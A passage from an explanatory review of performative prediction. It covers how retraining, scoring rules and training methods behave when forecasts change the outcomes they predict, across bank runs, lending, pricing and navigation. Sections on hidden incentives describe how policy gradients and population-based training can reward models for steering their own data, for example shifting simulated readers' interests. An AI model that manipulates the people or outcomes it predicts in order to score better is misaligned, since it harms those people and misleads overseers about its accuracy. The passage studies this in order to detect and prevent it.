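One correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. After an officer discovers a crime, the department draws a second ball and records the incident only if the two balls have different colours. If A gets 90 per cent of the patrols, the department discards 90 per cent of the incidents discovered there and only 10 per cent of those discovered in B. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is then x(1 − x)λ_A, and the chance of adding a black one is x(1 − x)λ_B. The ratio between these chances is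 λ_A/λ_B for any mix of balls, so the urn settles at the true ratio of crime rates.

They also applied this filter to an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. The predictions varied wildly between runs without the filter. Adding it made them vary around the correct ratio, although they remained noisy.

The filter discards the most data when patrols are most uneven. With a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, the department keeps only 18 per cent of discovered incidents. It could instead keep them all and weight each in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol in its area. Neither method helps an area that gets no patrols. Both also assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, an assumption that Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous.

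### Luck that fades and luck that returns

When a developer fits each model to all the data so far, each new batch matters less than the one before, like each new ball in an urn that keeps every ball. Suppose the developer has averaged 100 equal batches, and chance typically moves the frequency in a single batch by 4.5 percentage points. Chance in all future batches combined will typically move the average by less than half a point. The forecast may still drift if it isn't at a self-fulfilling value, but chance is unlikely to move it from one basin to another.

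If the developer fits each model only to the latest batch, the step size stays constant and the noise never fades. A forecast can then leave a basin long after it seems to have settled. Suppose a newspaper publishes one forecast for ten banks that each follow the bank-run curve, then publishes the share of banks that had runs as its next forecast. On this curve, the probability of a run is 0.081 if the forecast is 0 and 0.946 if it is 1, so that share is always partly random.

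Starting from a forecast of 0.9, a single batch moves the forecast below the dividing point of 0.6 only about once in 600 tries. But several slightly unusual batches in a row can also move it below 0.6, because the feedback pulls the forecast back only weakly near the middle of the range. On average, the forecast crosses 0.6 after 33 rounds. Starting from 0.1, a single batch moves it above 0.6 only about once in 110,000 tries, but on average it crosses after 102 rounds. The lower basin is harder to leave, so over a long period the forecast spends most of its time there, wherever it started.

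These waits grow roughly exponentially with the size of the batch. With 100 banks instead of ten, the average wait is very roughly 4,000 rounds from 0.9 and a billion from 0.1. A newspaper that updated its forecast every week would take about 80 years to leave the upper basin. Over the long run, the forecast would still spend most of its time in the lower basin, but in practice the first few rounds would decide the forecast.

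### Which basin wins in the very long run

Game theorists use the same idea to choose between equilibria. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) study a finite group of players who move toward whichever strategy has been doing better, but occasionally switch at random, which the paper calls mutation. Because mutations never stop, the group can leave any equilibrium, and it spends almost all its time at those that are hardest to leave. An equilibrium that keeps a share of the group's time as mutations become extremely rare is *stochastically stable*.

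Suppose ten firms choose between two technical standards, A and B, and each prefers A if at least four of the ten used it in the previous round. Each firm has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the other standard by mistake in any round. Moving the group from everyone using B to A takes four mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 500,000 rounds. Moving it from everyone using A to B takes seven, which happens about once in 800 billion rounds. The group therefore spends nearly all its time at A. If mistakes become rarer, the group spends an even larger share of its time at A in the long run, but takes longer to move there from B.

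This result doesn't carry over easily to retraining, because it depends on how likely mistakes are in each state. If firms made far more mistakes when everyone used A, the group could spend most of its time at B, even though leaving A requires more mistakes. Sampling noise also differs between states. With n outcomes, its variance is f(p)(1 − f(p))/n, which is small when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. On Dong and colleagues' curve, the noise disappears at 0 and 1, so a forecast that reaches either one never leaves, and long-run selection does not occur. The argument also requires the response curve to stay the same throughout the wait, and few populations would respond to forecasts in the same way for 80 years, let alone for a billion rounds.

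### Escapes without a second destination

A forecast can suddenly move away from a stable value even if no other stable value exists. *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002) analyses a government that repeatedly re-estimates how the economy responds to inflation, giving less weight to older data. Its estimates usually move toward an equilibrium with high inflation, where its beliefs match the data its own policy produces. But chance observations repeatedly lead it to cut inflation almost to zero. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* compares these episodes to the fall in American inflation under Paul Volcker, who became head of the Federal Reserve in 1979.

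The version of the model in *Escaping Nash inflation* has only one equilibrium. The government repeatedly escapes to low inflation, but that outcome is not stable. An observer who saw only one escape might easily mistake it for a move to a second stable point. The escapes continue because the government discounts old data. They would gradually stop if it gave all past data equal weight.

Although the timing of an escape is random, its route is fairly predictable. Many sequences of bad luck could push the government away from high inflation, but some are far more likely than others. As QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation* explains, Cho and colleagues derive a second equation for the most likely route using the theory of large deviations, which deals with the probabilities of rare events. A developer who knew the response curve and the noise could in principle do the same for a retrained model.

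### Beliefs that missing data protect

The high-inflation outcome is an example of a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. In this kind of equilibrium, everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything they observe. But the beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if people acted differently, because no one tries it and sees the result.

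Lending can produce such an equilibrium even if forecasts have no effect on whether anyone repays. Suppose that a bank lends to a group of applicants only if it estimates that at least 80 per cent will repay, and that the group's true repayment rate is 90 per cent. The bank makes 20 loans to the group. There is a 4.3 per cent chance that 15 or fewer borrowers repay. The bank's estimate is then at most 75 per cent, so it stops lending to the group and gets no more data about it. If the bank re-estimates the rate after every 20 loans, using only those 20, it will stop after 23 rounds on average. If it uses all its past loans, the chance that it ever stops is about one in twenty.

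When the bank overestimates a group's repayment rate, the error tends to correct itself, whereas an underestimate can last indefinitely. If only 70 per cent of a group would repay but the bank estimates 85 per cent, it makes the loans and soon sees the defaults.

A few loans made at random would show that the bank's belief about the group it rejects is false, whereas more data would only confirm a self-fulfilling forecast, because that forecast is true. The two effects can occur together, because the same model may set interest rates for some applicants and reject others.

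### Retraining on accepted applicants only

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines these two effects in one model. *Selective labels* are outcomes that a decision-maker records only for people it accepts. After each deployment, the bank sees every applicant's features but learns who repays only among applicants whose score reaches a threshold.

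They first show that retraining on accepted applicants can go badly wrong even if the model has no effect on the population. In their deliberately artificial example, every applicant would repay. A feature x equals −1 for 90 per cent of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ lies between 0 and some maximum B, and the bank accepts anyone whose score is at least 0. The function σ converts the score to a repayment probability, so a score of 0 means 50 per cent.

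With data on everyone, full retraining sets θ to 0, because any higher value would lower the forecast for the large group. If the bank starts with a positive θ and retrains only on accepted applicants, it sees only the small group. All of them repay, so retraining raises θ to B and leaves it there. With B = 3, the bank forecasts a repayment rate of 5 per cent for the 90 per cent of applicants it rejects, all of whom would repay. With the missing data, retraining therefore has a second destination, θ = B, and it ends at θ = 0 only if it starts there, with the bank accepting everyone.

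### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to include rejected applicants in training, even though nobody knows whether they would have repaid. For each one, the developer specifies a range that should contain the true repayment probability. Training then minimises the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus a smoothed version of the worst loss the ranges allow for rejected ones.

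In the example above, suppose the developer knows nothing about the rejected group and uses the full range from 0 to 1. If the bank starts at θ = B, minimising the combined loss gives 1.9σ(θ) = 1, so θ falls to about 0.105 in one round and stays there. This is close to the full-data answer of 0, but only because the worst-case loss pulls the forecast for rejected applicants toward 50 per cent, which is also what the full-data model forecasts for everyone in this example.

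A developer can narrow the range by assuming that similar applicants repay at similar rates. Suppose the repayment probability changes by at most one percentage point for each point of credit score. If applicants with a score of 60 repay 80 per cent of the time, those with a score of 50 must repay between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. Old records can also help, because earlier models may have accepted applicants whom the current one rejects. But if the model itself changes how likely people are to repay, the developer must widen the range to allow for this.

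The theory covers only weak feedback, where full retraining with complete data has one destination. If each round of this retraining multiplies the distance from the destination by at most c, and the robust update differs from the full-data update by at most κ, the robust model eventually stays within about κ/(1 − c) of the destination. Rejecting fewer applicants or narrowing the ranges reduces κ. The theorem does not show that robust retraining settles on a single model within this distance.

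Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit-score data. The bank saw 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, and its forecasts changed their credit scores. The training objective also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. The robust method ended closer than any competing method to the model that full retraining reached with complete data. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds rather than just the latest made almost no difference, because the older models had rejected mostly the same people.

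One competing method had nearly the same loss as retraining with complete data, even though its parameters were further from the full-data model. So a model can end up some distance from the intended destination without performing noticeably worse. The simulation compares every method with a single run on complete data, so it measures how close each one gets to that run's destination, but it doesn't test how missing outcomes affect which of several destinations retraining reaches.

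The remedy requires a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants. A bank cannot establish this limit from records of accepted applicants, because two populations could repay identically above the threshold and very differently below it. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore also estimated the limit by accepting 2,000 simulated applicants at random. The estimate was nearly twice the true value, and the final model was about 70 per cent further from the full-data model than with the correct limit, although its loss rose by only 0.001. A limit of half the true value brought the model closer than the correct one did, but with a limit that low, the ranges may no longer contain the true repayment rates and the guarantee can fail. A bank that wants a reliable limit must either trust an expert's judgement or lend to some people its model would reject.

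## What happens when training rewards the model's influence

The kinds of retraining described so far fit a model to outcomes as if the forecast had no effect on them. Retraining can make a bank run likely or unlikely, but no update reinforces a forecast because of the outcomes it causes. Some other training methods do reinforce forecasts for that reason, and they can settle on a different forecast from the same starting point. A developer may adopt one of these methods without noticing the difference.

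### The two parts of the gradient

For a single forecast p under the loss ½(p − y)², the performative gradient is the sum of p − f(p) and (½ − p) f′(p). Repeated gradient descent uses only the first term. The second term is the change in the loss caused by the forecast's effect on the event's probability.

The gradient usually omits the model's influence on the outcome, because a recorded outcome is a number that the software computing gradients treats as a constant. If the program contains a formula for f(p), the developer needs a *stop-gradient* to get the same result, which is an instruction that keeps a quantity's value but sets its derivative to zero. Treutlein and Hudson use the term more broadly, for any procedure that improves p while holding f(p) fixed.

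On a rising curve, the second part always pushes the forecast away from one half. When the forecast is below one half, this part is positive, so descent lowers the forecast. When the forecast is above one half, this part is negative, so descent raises it. Either way, the event moves closer to impossible or certain, which makes it easier to predict.

### Estimating the model's effect

A developer who wants to use both parts has to find out how the model changes the data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) introduced *performative gradient descent* for this purpose in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. They assume the developer knows the general form of the data distribution, such as a normal distribution with a fixed spread, but not how its parameters m(θ) depend on the deployed model θ.

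1. Deploy H models in succession, using ordinary repeated gradient descent, and estimate m(θ) for each from its data.
2. In each later round, compare the current model with the previous H. The changes in m, set against the changes in θ, give an estimate of the derivative dm/dθ.
3. Average the gradient of the loss over the latest data to get the first part.
4. To get the second part, multiply the loss on each data point by how much more common that point would become if θ changed, and average the results.
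5. Take a step against the sum of the two parts.

For a yes-or-no event, m is the response curve f. The loss is ½(1 − p)² if the event happens and ½p² if it doesn't. The first loss minus the second is ½ − p, so step 4 gives (½ − p) f′(p). The developer needs to estimate only the slope f′(p).

Suppose the newspaper on the bank-run curve publishes a forecast of 0.5 and then one of 0.488. With unlimited data, it would see runs in 47.6 per cent of cases under the first forecast and 46.1 per cent under the second, which gives a slope of about 1.24, very close to the true one. With finite data, it would need about 350,000 outcomes under each forecast to bring the typical error in the slope down to 0.1. A larger gap between the forecasts would make the difference easier to measure, but the slope might change between them. The error bound of Izzo and colleagues reflects both problems, with one term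 that grows with the step size and another that grows as the step size shrinks.

The method also requires H to be at least the number of parameters in the model. A developer would therefore need millions of deployments before using it on a network with millions of parameters.

The convergence theorem covers a model with one parameter and normally distributed data. It assumes, among other things, that the performative risk is convex. The algorithm then approaches a point where the performative gradient is close to zero. How close depends on the error δ in the estimates of m, and progress stops after a number of rounds proportional to δ raised to the power −4/5. The claim that the algorithm finds the best model relies on convexity, because a convex risk is lowest where its gradient is zero. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, objects that this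 convexity is hard to verify.

Performative gradient descent generally moves away from stable points, though people sometimes describe it as another way to find them. In one example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is zθ and the average of z is a₁θ + a₀. If a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.5, the stable point is −0.5, while the performative risk is lowest at −0.25.

They also simulated a shop that sets prices for five goods, where demand for each falls as its price rises. Full retraining treats demand as fixed, so it kept every price at the permitted maximum. Performative gradient descent followed ordinary gradient descent while it collected its first data, then reversed direction and reached prices that brought in more revenue. In a simulated spam filter, performative gradient descent had a loss about 9 per cent lower than that of repeated gradient descent. In a regression problem whose stable point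 was far from the optimum, its loss was less than a tenth as large. These tests favoured the algorithm because the simulated data had the form it assumes. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), the same researchers later extended the method to populations that take time to adapt to a new model.

### One start and two destinations

On the curve of Dong and colleagues, starting points between 0.227 and 0.399 lead to 1 under retraining but to 0 under gradient descent on the performative risk. In that range, the two parts of the risk's gradient have opposite signs, and the part that retraining leaves out, which comes from the model's influence on the data, is larger.

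At a forecast of 0.3, for example, the event happens with probability 0.383. The first part of the gradient is −0.083, so retraining raises the forecast. The second part is 0.412, five times as large and in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.2 and exact gradients, the two procedures give these forecasts:

| Round | Retraining | Descent of performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
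| 1 | 0.317 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.004 |

Retraining moves the forecast past 0.399, where the performative risk peaks, so the expected loss rises from 0.122 to 0.137 before falling towards zero. Both procedures end with a perfectly accurate forecast and no loss, but the event is certain in one case and impossible in the other.

On the bank-run curve, the same difference between the procedures can harm the depositors. The dividing point is 0.6 for retraining but about 0.516 for descent on the performative risk, which peaks there. A newspaper that starts with a forecast of 0.55 and retrains ends at 0.1. If it descends the performative risk instead, it ends at 1, and the run then happens with probability 0.946. On both curves, the dividing point is closer to one half for descent than for retraining, because the second part of the gradient pushes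 forecasts away from one half. This can favour either the higher or the lower destination, and the loss does not depend on whether anyone wants the event to happen.

The final forecasts on the bank-run curve are false, unlike those on Dong and colleagues' curve. When descent starts from a low forecast, it ends at about 3 per cent, but a run then happens with a probability of about 8 per cent. The loss there is 0.039, compared with 0.045 for the true forecast of 10 per cent. The lowest loss on the curve is 0.027, for the forecast that a run is certain.

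### Why predictable outcomes score better

The expected score of a true forecast, G(p), is convex in the true probability p because the scoring rule is proper. The expected score of any fixed forecast is a straight line in p. The true forecast scores at least as well as any other, so G(p) equals the highest of these lines at each p. Under squared error, G is lowest at one half and highest at 0 and 1, so true forecasts score better when the outcome is more predictable.

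When the forecast can't influence the event, this does no harm, because the forecaster can't make the event more predictable. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, McCarthy stated in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast could influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules has made the same assumption.

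With influence, the expected score of announcing p is S(p, f(p)). If the scoring rule and the curve are smooth, its derivative is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p) f′(p).

At a self-fulfilling forecast strictly between 0 and 1, only the second term remains. Unless G or the response curve is flat there, the forecaster can raise its expected score under any smooth proper scoring rule by moving its forecast slightly away from the true probability.

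Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. First, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response curve on which that forecast is the only self-fulfilling one but another forecast has a higher expected score. The curve's slope stays below 1 in absolute value. Second, if a smooth response curve is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and self-fulfilling.

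The error can be large even when the influence is weak. Suppose that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 12.5 per cent, but the optimal forecast under squared error is 0, and an event that the forecaster called impossible then happens one time in ten. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for linear responses with a slope of up to one half, the largest possible error is half the slope, as in this example. They also ran a simulation with five possible outcomes, in which they drew 1,000 random linear responses and computed the optimal forecast for 948 of them. On average, the optimal forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the self-fulfilling forecast, with distance measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

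A different scoring rule can reduce the error. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a rule with exponentially growing stakes that brings the optimal forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided the slope has a known limit. But the rule's penalties are extremely uneven. For slopes of up to 1 and errors below 0.7 percentage points, it penalizes a small misreport near two thirds about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. They prove that any rule this accurate has a similar defect, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

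The exponential rule still favours one self-fulfilling forecast over the others. Its stakes grow with the probability of whichever outcome the developer lists first, so it always favours the self-fulfilling forecast that gives that outcome the highest probability. The seemingly arbitrary order of the outcomes therefore affects how likely a run is. On the bank-run curve, the best forecast of a run is close to 0.9 if the developer lists "run" first and close to 0.1 if the developer lists "no run" first.

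### Two optima around one stable point

Rewarding influence can also create more than one possible final forecast where retraining has only one. Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The slope is below 1, so retraining ends at the only self-fulfilling forecast, 0.5, from every start. But the performative risk is 0.1 + 0.1p − 0.1p², which is highest at 0.5. Descent on this risk moves the forecast to 0 if it starts below 0.5 and to 1 if it starts above. The event then happens with probability 0.2 or 0.8, respectively, so each final forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. Each still has a lower loss (0.1) than the accurate forecast of 0.5 (0.125).

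Miller and colleagues identify the general pattern behind this example. In their construction where retraining converges to the worst model, the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ) times the squared size of θ, where γ and β are again the curvature and smoothness of the loss. This failure occurs whenever the sensitivity ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the limit for convergence. The gap between the risk at the stable point and the lowest risk grows without bound as the allowed range of θ widens.

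They also prove that the performative risk is convex below half the limit if the data satisfy a condition called *mixture dominance*. Under this condition, any fixed model's loss on the data produced by a weighted average of two models is no higher than its loss on a mix, with the same weights, of the data each model produces separately. Any event whose probability is a straight-line function of the parameters meets this condition. For a single forecast, half the limit is a slope of 0.5, which explains why a slope of 0.6 produces two separate optima.

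Strong influence does not always have this effect. Miller and colleagues describe a forecast of the winning margin in an election, where predicting a landslide keeps some voters at home. In a version with a single number, the margin is g + μθ plus random noise, where θ is the forecast. The expected squared error is ((1 − μ)θ − g)² plus the variance of the noise, which the forecast can't change. As long as μ isn't 1, the loss is lowest at θ = g/(1 − μ), where the forecast equals the average margin. Distorting a probability, by contrast, is rewarded because it makes the outcome less variable.

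Zhao shows that somewhat weaker conditions can replace strong convexity of the loss, but he assumes that the optimal model is also stable. According to Oesterheld and colleagues' second theorem, this is almost never true of a forecast whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Zhao also discusses a method by Jagadeesan and co-authors that doesn't need convexity. It involves trying out models across the whole range of possible parameters, which is often infeasible. Even if this were feasible for forecasts of a bank's prospects, it would mean deliberately publishing many of them to see what happens.

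### How influence enters by accident

A developer who uses an ordinary scoring rule and intends only to train an accurate forecaster can still reward influence. This can happen with *policy gradients*, a reinforcement learning method. The model announces random variations on its current forecast, and training makes the variations that scored well more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this follows the gradient of S(p, f(p)), because each score includes the announcement's effect on the outcome.

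Suppose the curve is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and the current forecast is 0.6, so the event has probability 0.56. Ordinary retraining lowers the forecast. A policy-gradient method that tries 0.55 and 0.65 raises it, because the average loss is 0.1248 at 0.55 and 0.1228 at 0.65, and the forecast eventually reaches 1. Both methods use squared error and outcomes from the same population. The only difference is that ordinary retraining differentiates the loss with the outcome held fixed, while the policy-gradient method compares the losses that followed different announcements. Recording the average score of every possible forecast and then announcing the best one has the same result as policy gradients.

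The standard used to judge a forecaster can matter in the same way. *Regret* is the gap between a forecaster's total score and the best alternative's. Treutlein and Hudson score the alternatives on the outcomes that occurred and show that low regret then requires accurate forecasts. Jagadeesan and co-authors score each alternative on the outcomes it would have caused, in which case low regret requires a performative optimum.

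Selection among several trained models can also reward influence, even if each model uses a stop-gradient. In the restaurant example at full influence (k = 4), when 55 per cent of restaurants would survive without the model, ordinary retraining ends at a forecast of either 2.7 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.013, or 98.3 per cent, with an expected loss of 0.008. If a developer tries different starting forecasts in separate towns and keeps the version with the lowest loss, that version will be one that helped nearly every restaurant to survive. If only 45 per cent would survive without the model, the losses are reversed, and the developer keeps a version under which nearly every restaurant closes. Treutlein and Hudson make the same point about searches for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Choosing settings by their accumulated loss favours those that lead to predictable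 outcomes.

### Testing for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran small experiments to find out when this happens. They call an incentive *hidden* if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. They mainly suspected *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

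In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round, each with an average of zero. Within a round, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the error later, so it lowers the total error in the long run if that variance is above 0.25.

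The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in any round, but an agent that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents only on their immediate reward, so an agent passes the test if it defects. If it cooperated, that would mean training had rewarded its effect on its own future circumstances.

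Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Those trained with population-based training often failed, especially with large populations and short intervals between replacements. The task and rewards were the same in both cases.

Krueger and colleagues trace the failures to two mechanisms. The first is a longer horizon. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised the total reward over an interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second is a correlation between an agent's present and past behaviour, which explains why population-based training fails even with one-round intervals. An agent that switches to defection earns ½ in the first round but −½ in the next because of its earlier defection. It then ranks below the cooperators, who still earn 0.

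This second mechanism does not require a population. In *Q-learning*, an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Because it tends to repeat its actions, most of its experience of cooperating comes after cooperating, and most of its experience of defecting comes after defecting, so cooperation can look about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, agents that considered only their immediate reward ended up cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour showed no sign of fading in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. However, Krueger and colleagues had to start the agents with a particular artificial memory and first state. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect, so the result is evidence that the failure can occur, but not that it is common.

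A third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a reader would click on, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Readers became more interested in the topics they saw there, and their loyalty to the service rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. The researchers ran 20 trials with groups of 20 networks, with and without copying the most accurate networks every ten rounds.

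Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and increased the total change in interests. In most runs, a single type of reader dominated after a few hundred rounds. Above 60 per cent accuracy, networks in the copying trials had changed their readers more than equally accurate networks in the other trials, but below 60 per cent they had changed them less. The simulation is built so that recommendations change readers, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real service. But the comparison shows that selecting for accuracy alone can increase the change. Krueger and colleagues report that this result depends on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

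### Moving learners between environments

Their remedy is *context swapping*. The developer runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours learners that do this. If there are more learners than rounds between selections, no learner returns to the same copy in that time.

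In the two small tests, context swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. All the Q-learning agents passed. On the simulated news service, however, swapping did not significantly affect how much the readers changed under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no copying. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies develop different readerships, so the best predictions for one are wrong for another.

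The remedy also depends on a delay between the influence and the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an action affects the reward one round later, when another agent has taken over. A published forecast of a bank run changes the probability of the event on which that forecast is scored. Moving the forecaster to another bank once the outcome is known would be too late to separate the forecast's influence from its reward. A developer who used policy gradients would still be maximising S(p, f(p)) at every bank, and on the bank-run curve the forecast with the highest expected score would still be 1.

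## When retraining reaches no single stable point

Retraining may never reach a stable point, even when one exists. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, although 0 is stable. The example fits a navigation service that divides drivers between a northern and a southern road. Let θ be the share of drivers it sends south minus the share it sends north. The southern road then takes εθ minutes longer than the northern one, where ε measures how much crowding slows traffic. Full retraining treats the latest travel times as fixed, so the new version sends everyone along the road that was faster. If 51 per cent of drivers went south, the next version sends them all north, and the one after that sends them all south.

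The only stable model, θ = 0, divides the drivers evenly. Full retraining doesn't reach it because, with travel times held fixed, the average trip time is linear in θ and so is lowest at one end of the range. Repeated gradient descent with small steps converges to the even split because each step multiplies θ by a number slightly less than 1.

Retraining can still cycle when the loss is curved but has a kink. In a second counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers filled in, the outcome is y = 0.25θ and the loss is 10 max(−1, yθ) + ½(θ − 1)². A model with θ = 2 produces y = 0.5, for which the best fit is θ = −2. That model produces y = −0.5, for which the best fit is θ = 2 again. A stable point exists at about θ = 0.29, but full retraining jumps over it in every round.

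Other problems have no stable point. Suppose that a school gives extra help to students whose forecast probability of graduating is below ½. In an extreme version, all students are alike, everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. A forecast below ½ then makes graduation certain, and a forecast of ½ or more makes it impossible. Full retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, and each is completely wrong. This is another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with a school added.

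Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable point exists if the parameters have a limited range, the data change continuously with the model, and the loss is continuous and convex. When strong feedback keeps full retraining from reaching it, a developer might try smaller steps, averaging or a more elaborate procedure.

### Why no method is fast on every problem

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study whether any procedure could find a stable point quickly. They write ρ for εβ/γ. By Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, one round of full retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most ρ, so full retraining always converges if ρ is below 1.

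A model is δ-stable if switching to any other permitted model would lower the loss on the current data by at most δ, as estimated from the gradient. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a δ-stable model is PPAD-hard for every small enough δ, even when ρ exceeds 1 by only a constant multiple of δ.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, although finding one may be hard. They can be pictured using the haunted house from the discussion of path-following methods, but with one-way doors and at most one door in and one door out of each room. The first room has only a door out. The path from there must end somewhere, so at least one other room also has only one door. A PPAD problem amounts to finding any such room in a house with exponentially many rooms, given a short program that lists the doors of each. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is among the hardest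 problems in PPAD. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

The result holds even for simple problems in which the loss is half the squared distance between the model and the data point, the data point is an affine (straight-line) function of the model, and every parameter lies between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.001, these problems are already hard at ρ = 1.07.

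Without limits on the parameters, anyone who knew the response could find the stable point by solving a set of linear equations. When each parameter must lie between 0 and 1, the equations depend on which parameters of the stable model are at 0, which are at 1 and which are in between. Twenty parameters allow about 3.5 billion combinations. A method might avoid checking them all, but the theorem implies that no method can find a stable point quickly in every case unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

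### Turning any fixed-point problem into retraining

The main idea of the proof is short. Let T be any continuous function that turns each permitted model into another permitted model, and suppose that someone wants to find a point where T(θ) = θ. Imagine a population that responds to the model θ with the data point

z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Under the squared loss, the best fit to a single data point is that point itself, so full retraining replaces θ by (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ). The model stays the same exactly when T(θ) = θ. A general method for finding stable models would therefore also solve any fixed-point problem of this kind, including the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium.

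The formula also shows why the hardness begins so close to ρ = 1. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most K, the population's response stretches them by a factor of at most 1 + λK. With K = 10 and λ = 0.001, ρ is at most 1.01. A small λ keeps this bound near 1, but it also means the answer must be more precise, because each refit moves the model only λ times as far as T would. To find a point that T moves by at most 0.1, one needs a model that a refit moves by at most 0.0001.

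This update has the same form as a gradient step of size λ on a problem whose response is T, so smaller steps don't remove the difficulty.

A second result, from Anagnostides and colleagues, holds without any unproved assumption about PPAD. Even if a developer can deploy any model and then learn the exact best fit to the data it produces, the number of refits needed to find a stable model grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. This is true even when ρ is barely above 1. The proof uses a 1989 theorem about fixed points by Hirsch and co-authors. For example, if T(θ) − θ changes by at most one unit per unit of θ, and the aim is to find a point that T moves by at most 0.05, each additional parameter multiplies the theorem's minimum number of steps by ten.

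The two results describe different obstacles. If the response is a straight-line function of d parameters, a developer with exact data can learn all of it from d + 1 deployments but still faces a hard calculation. If the response can have any continuous shape, the developer must first observe how people react to an enormous number of models, and unlimited computing power doesn't reduce that number.

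### How narrow the boundary is

At ρ = 1, full retraining can fail, but other methods work, including *Halpern iteration*, which averages each refit with the starting model and gives the starting model less weight in every round. For the response curve f(p) = 1 − p, full retraining from 0.2 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. Halpern iteration from the same start gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.44 and 0.5, and converges to the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.5. In general, the number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/δ.

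When ρ is slightly above 1, an algorithm by Anagnostides and colleagues stays fast even when δ is tiny, but it requires ρ − 1 to be at most about δ⁴. A 2025 method by Diakonikolas works for ρ − 1 up to about δ, but slows down much more as δ shrinks. Since the hardness result also begins where ρ − 1 is a multiple of δ, the problem goes from manageable to intractable over a very small range of feedback strengths.

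So developers can't expect any general retraining rule to reach a stable point quickly in every problem with feedback above this range. The results do not show that any particular credit model or navigation service is hard to stabilise, because the difficult populations were constructed to encode other problems and need either many parameters or extreme precision. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to ordinary strategic classification, where people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. They suspect this case may be easier.

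For a single forecast and a continuous response curve, a self-fulfilling forecast is easy to find at any feedback strength. The developer announces 0.5 and checks whether the event happens more or less often than that. If it happens less often, there is a self-fulfilling forecast below 0.5, and if more often, there is one above. Repeating this with the midpoint of the remaining interval locates a self-fulfilling forecast to within 0.001 in ten deployments. On the bank-run curve this method ends at 0.1, and on the curve of Dong and colleagues it ends at 1. No method in this section, including this one, takes into account whether the outcome is good.

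### Stable mixtures of models
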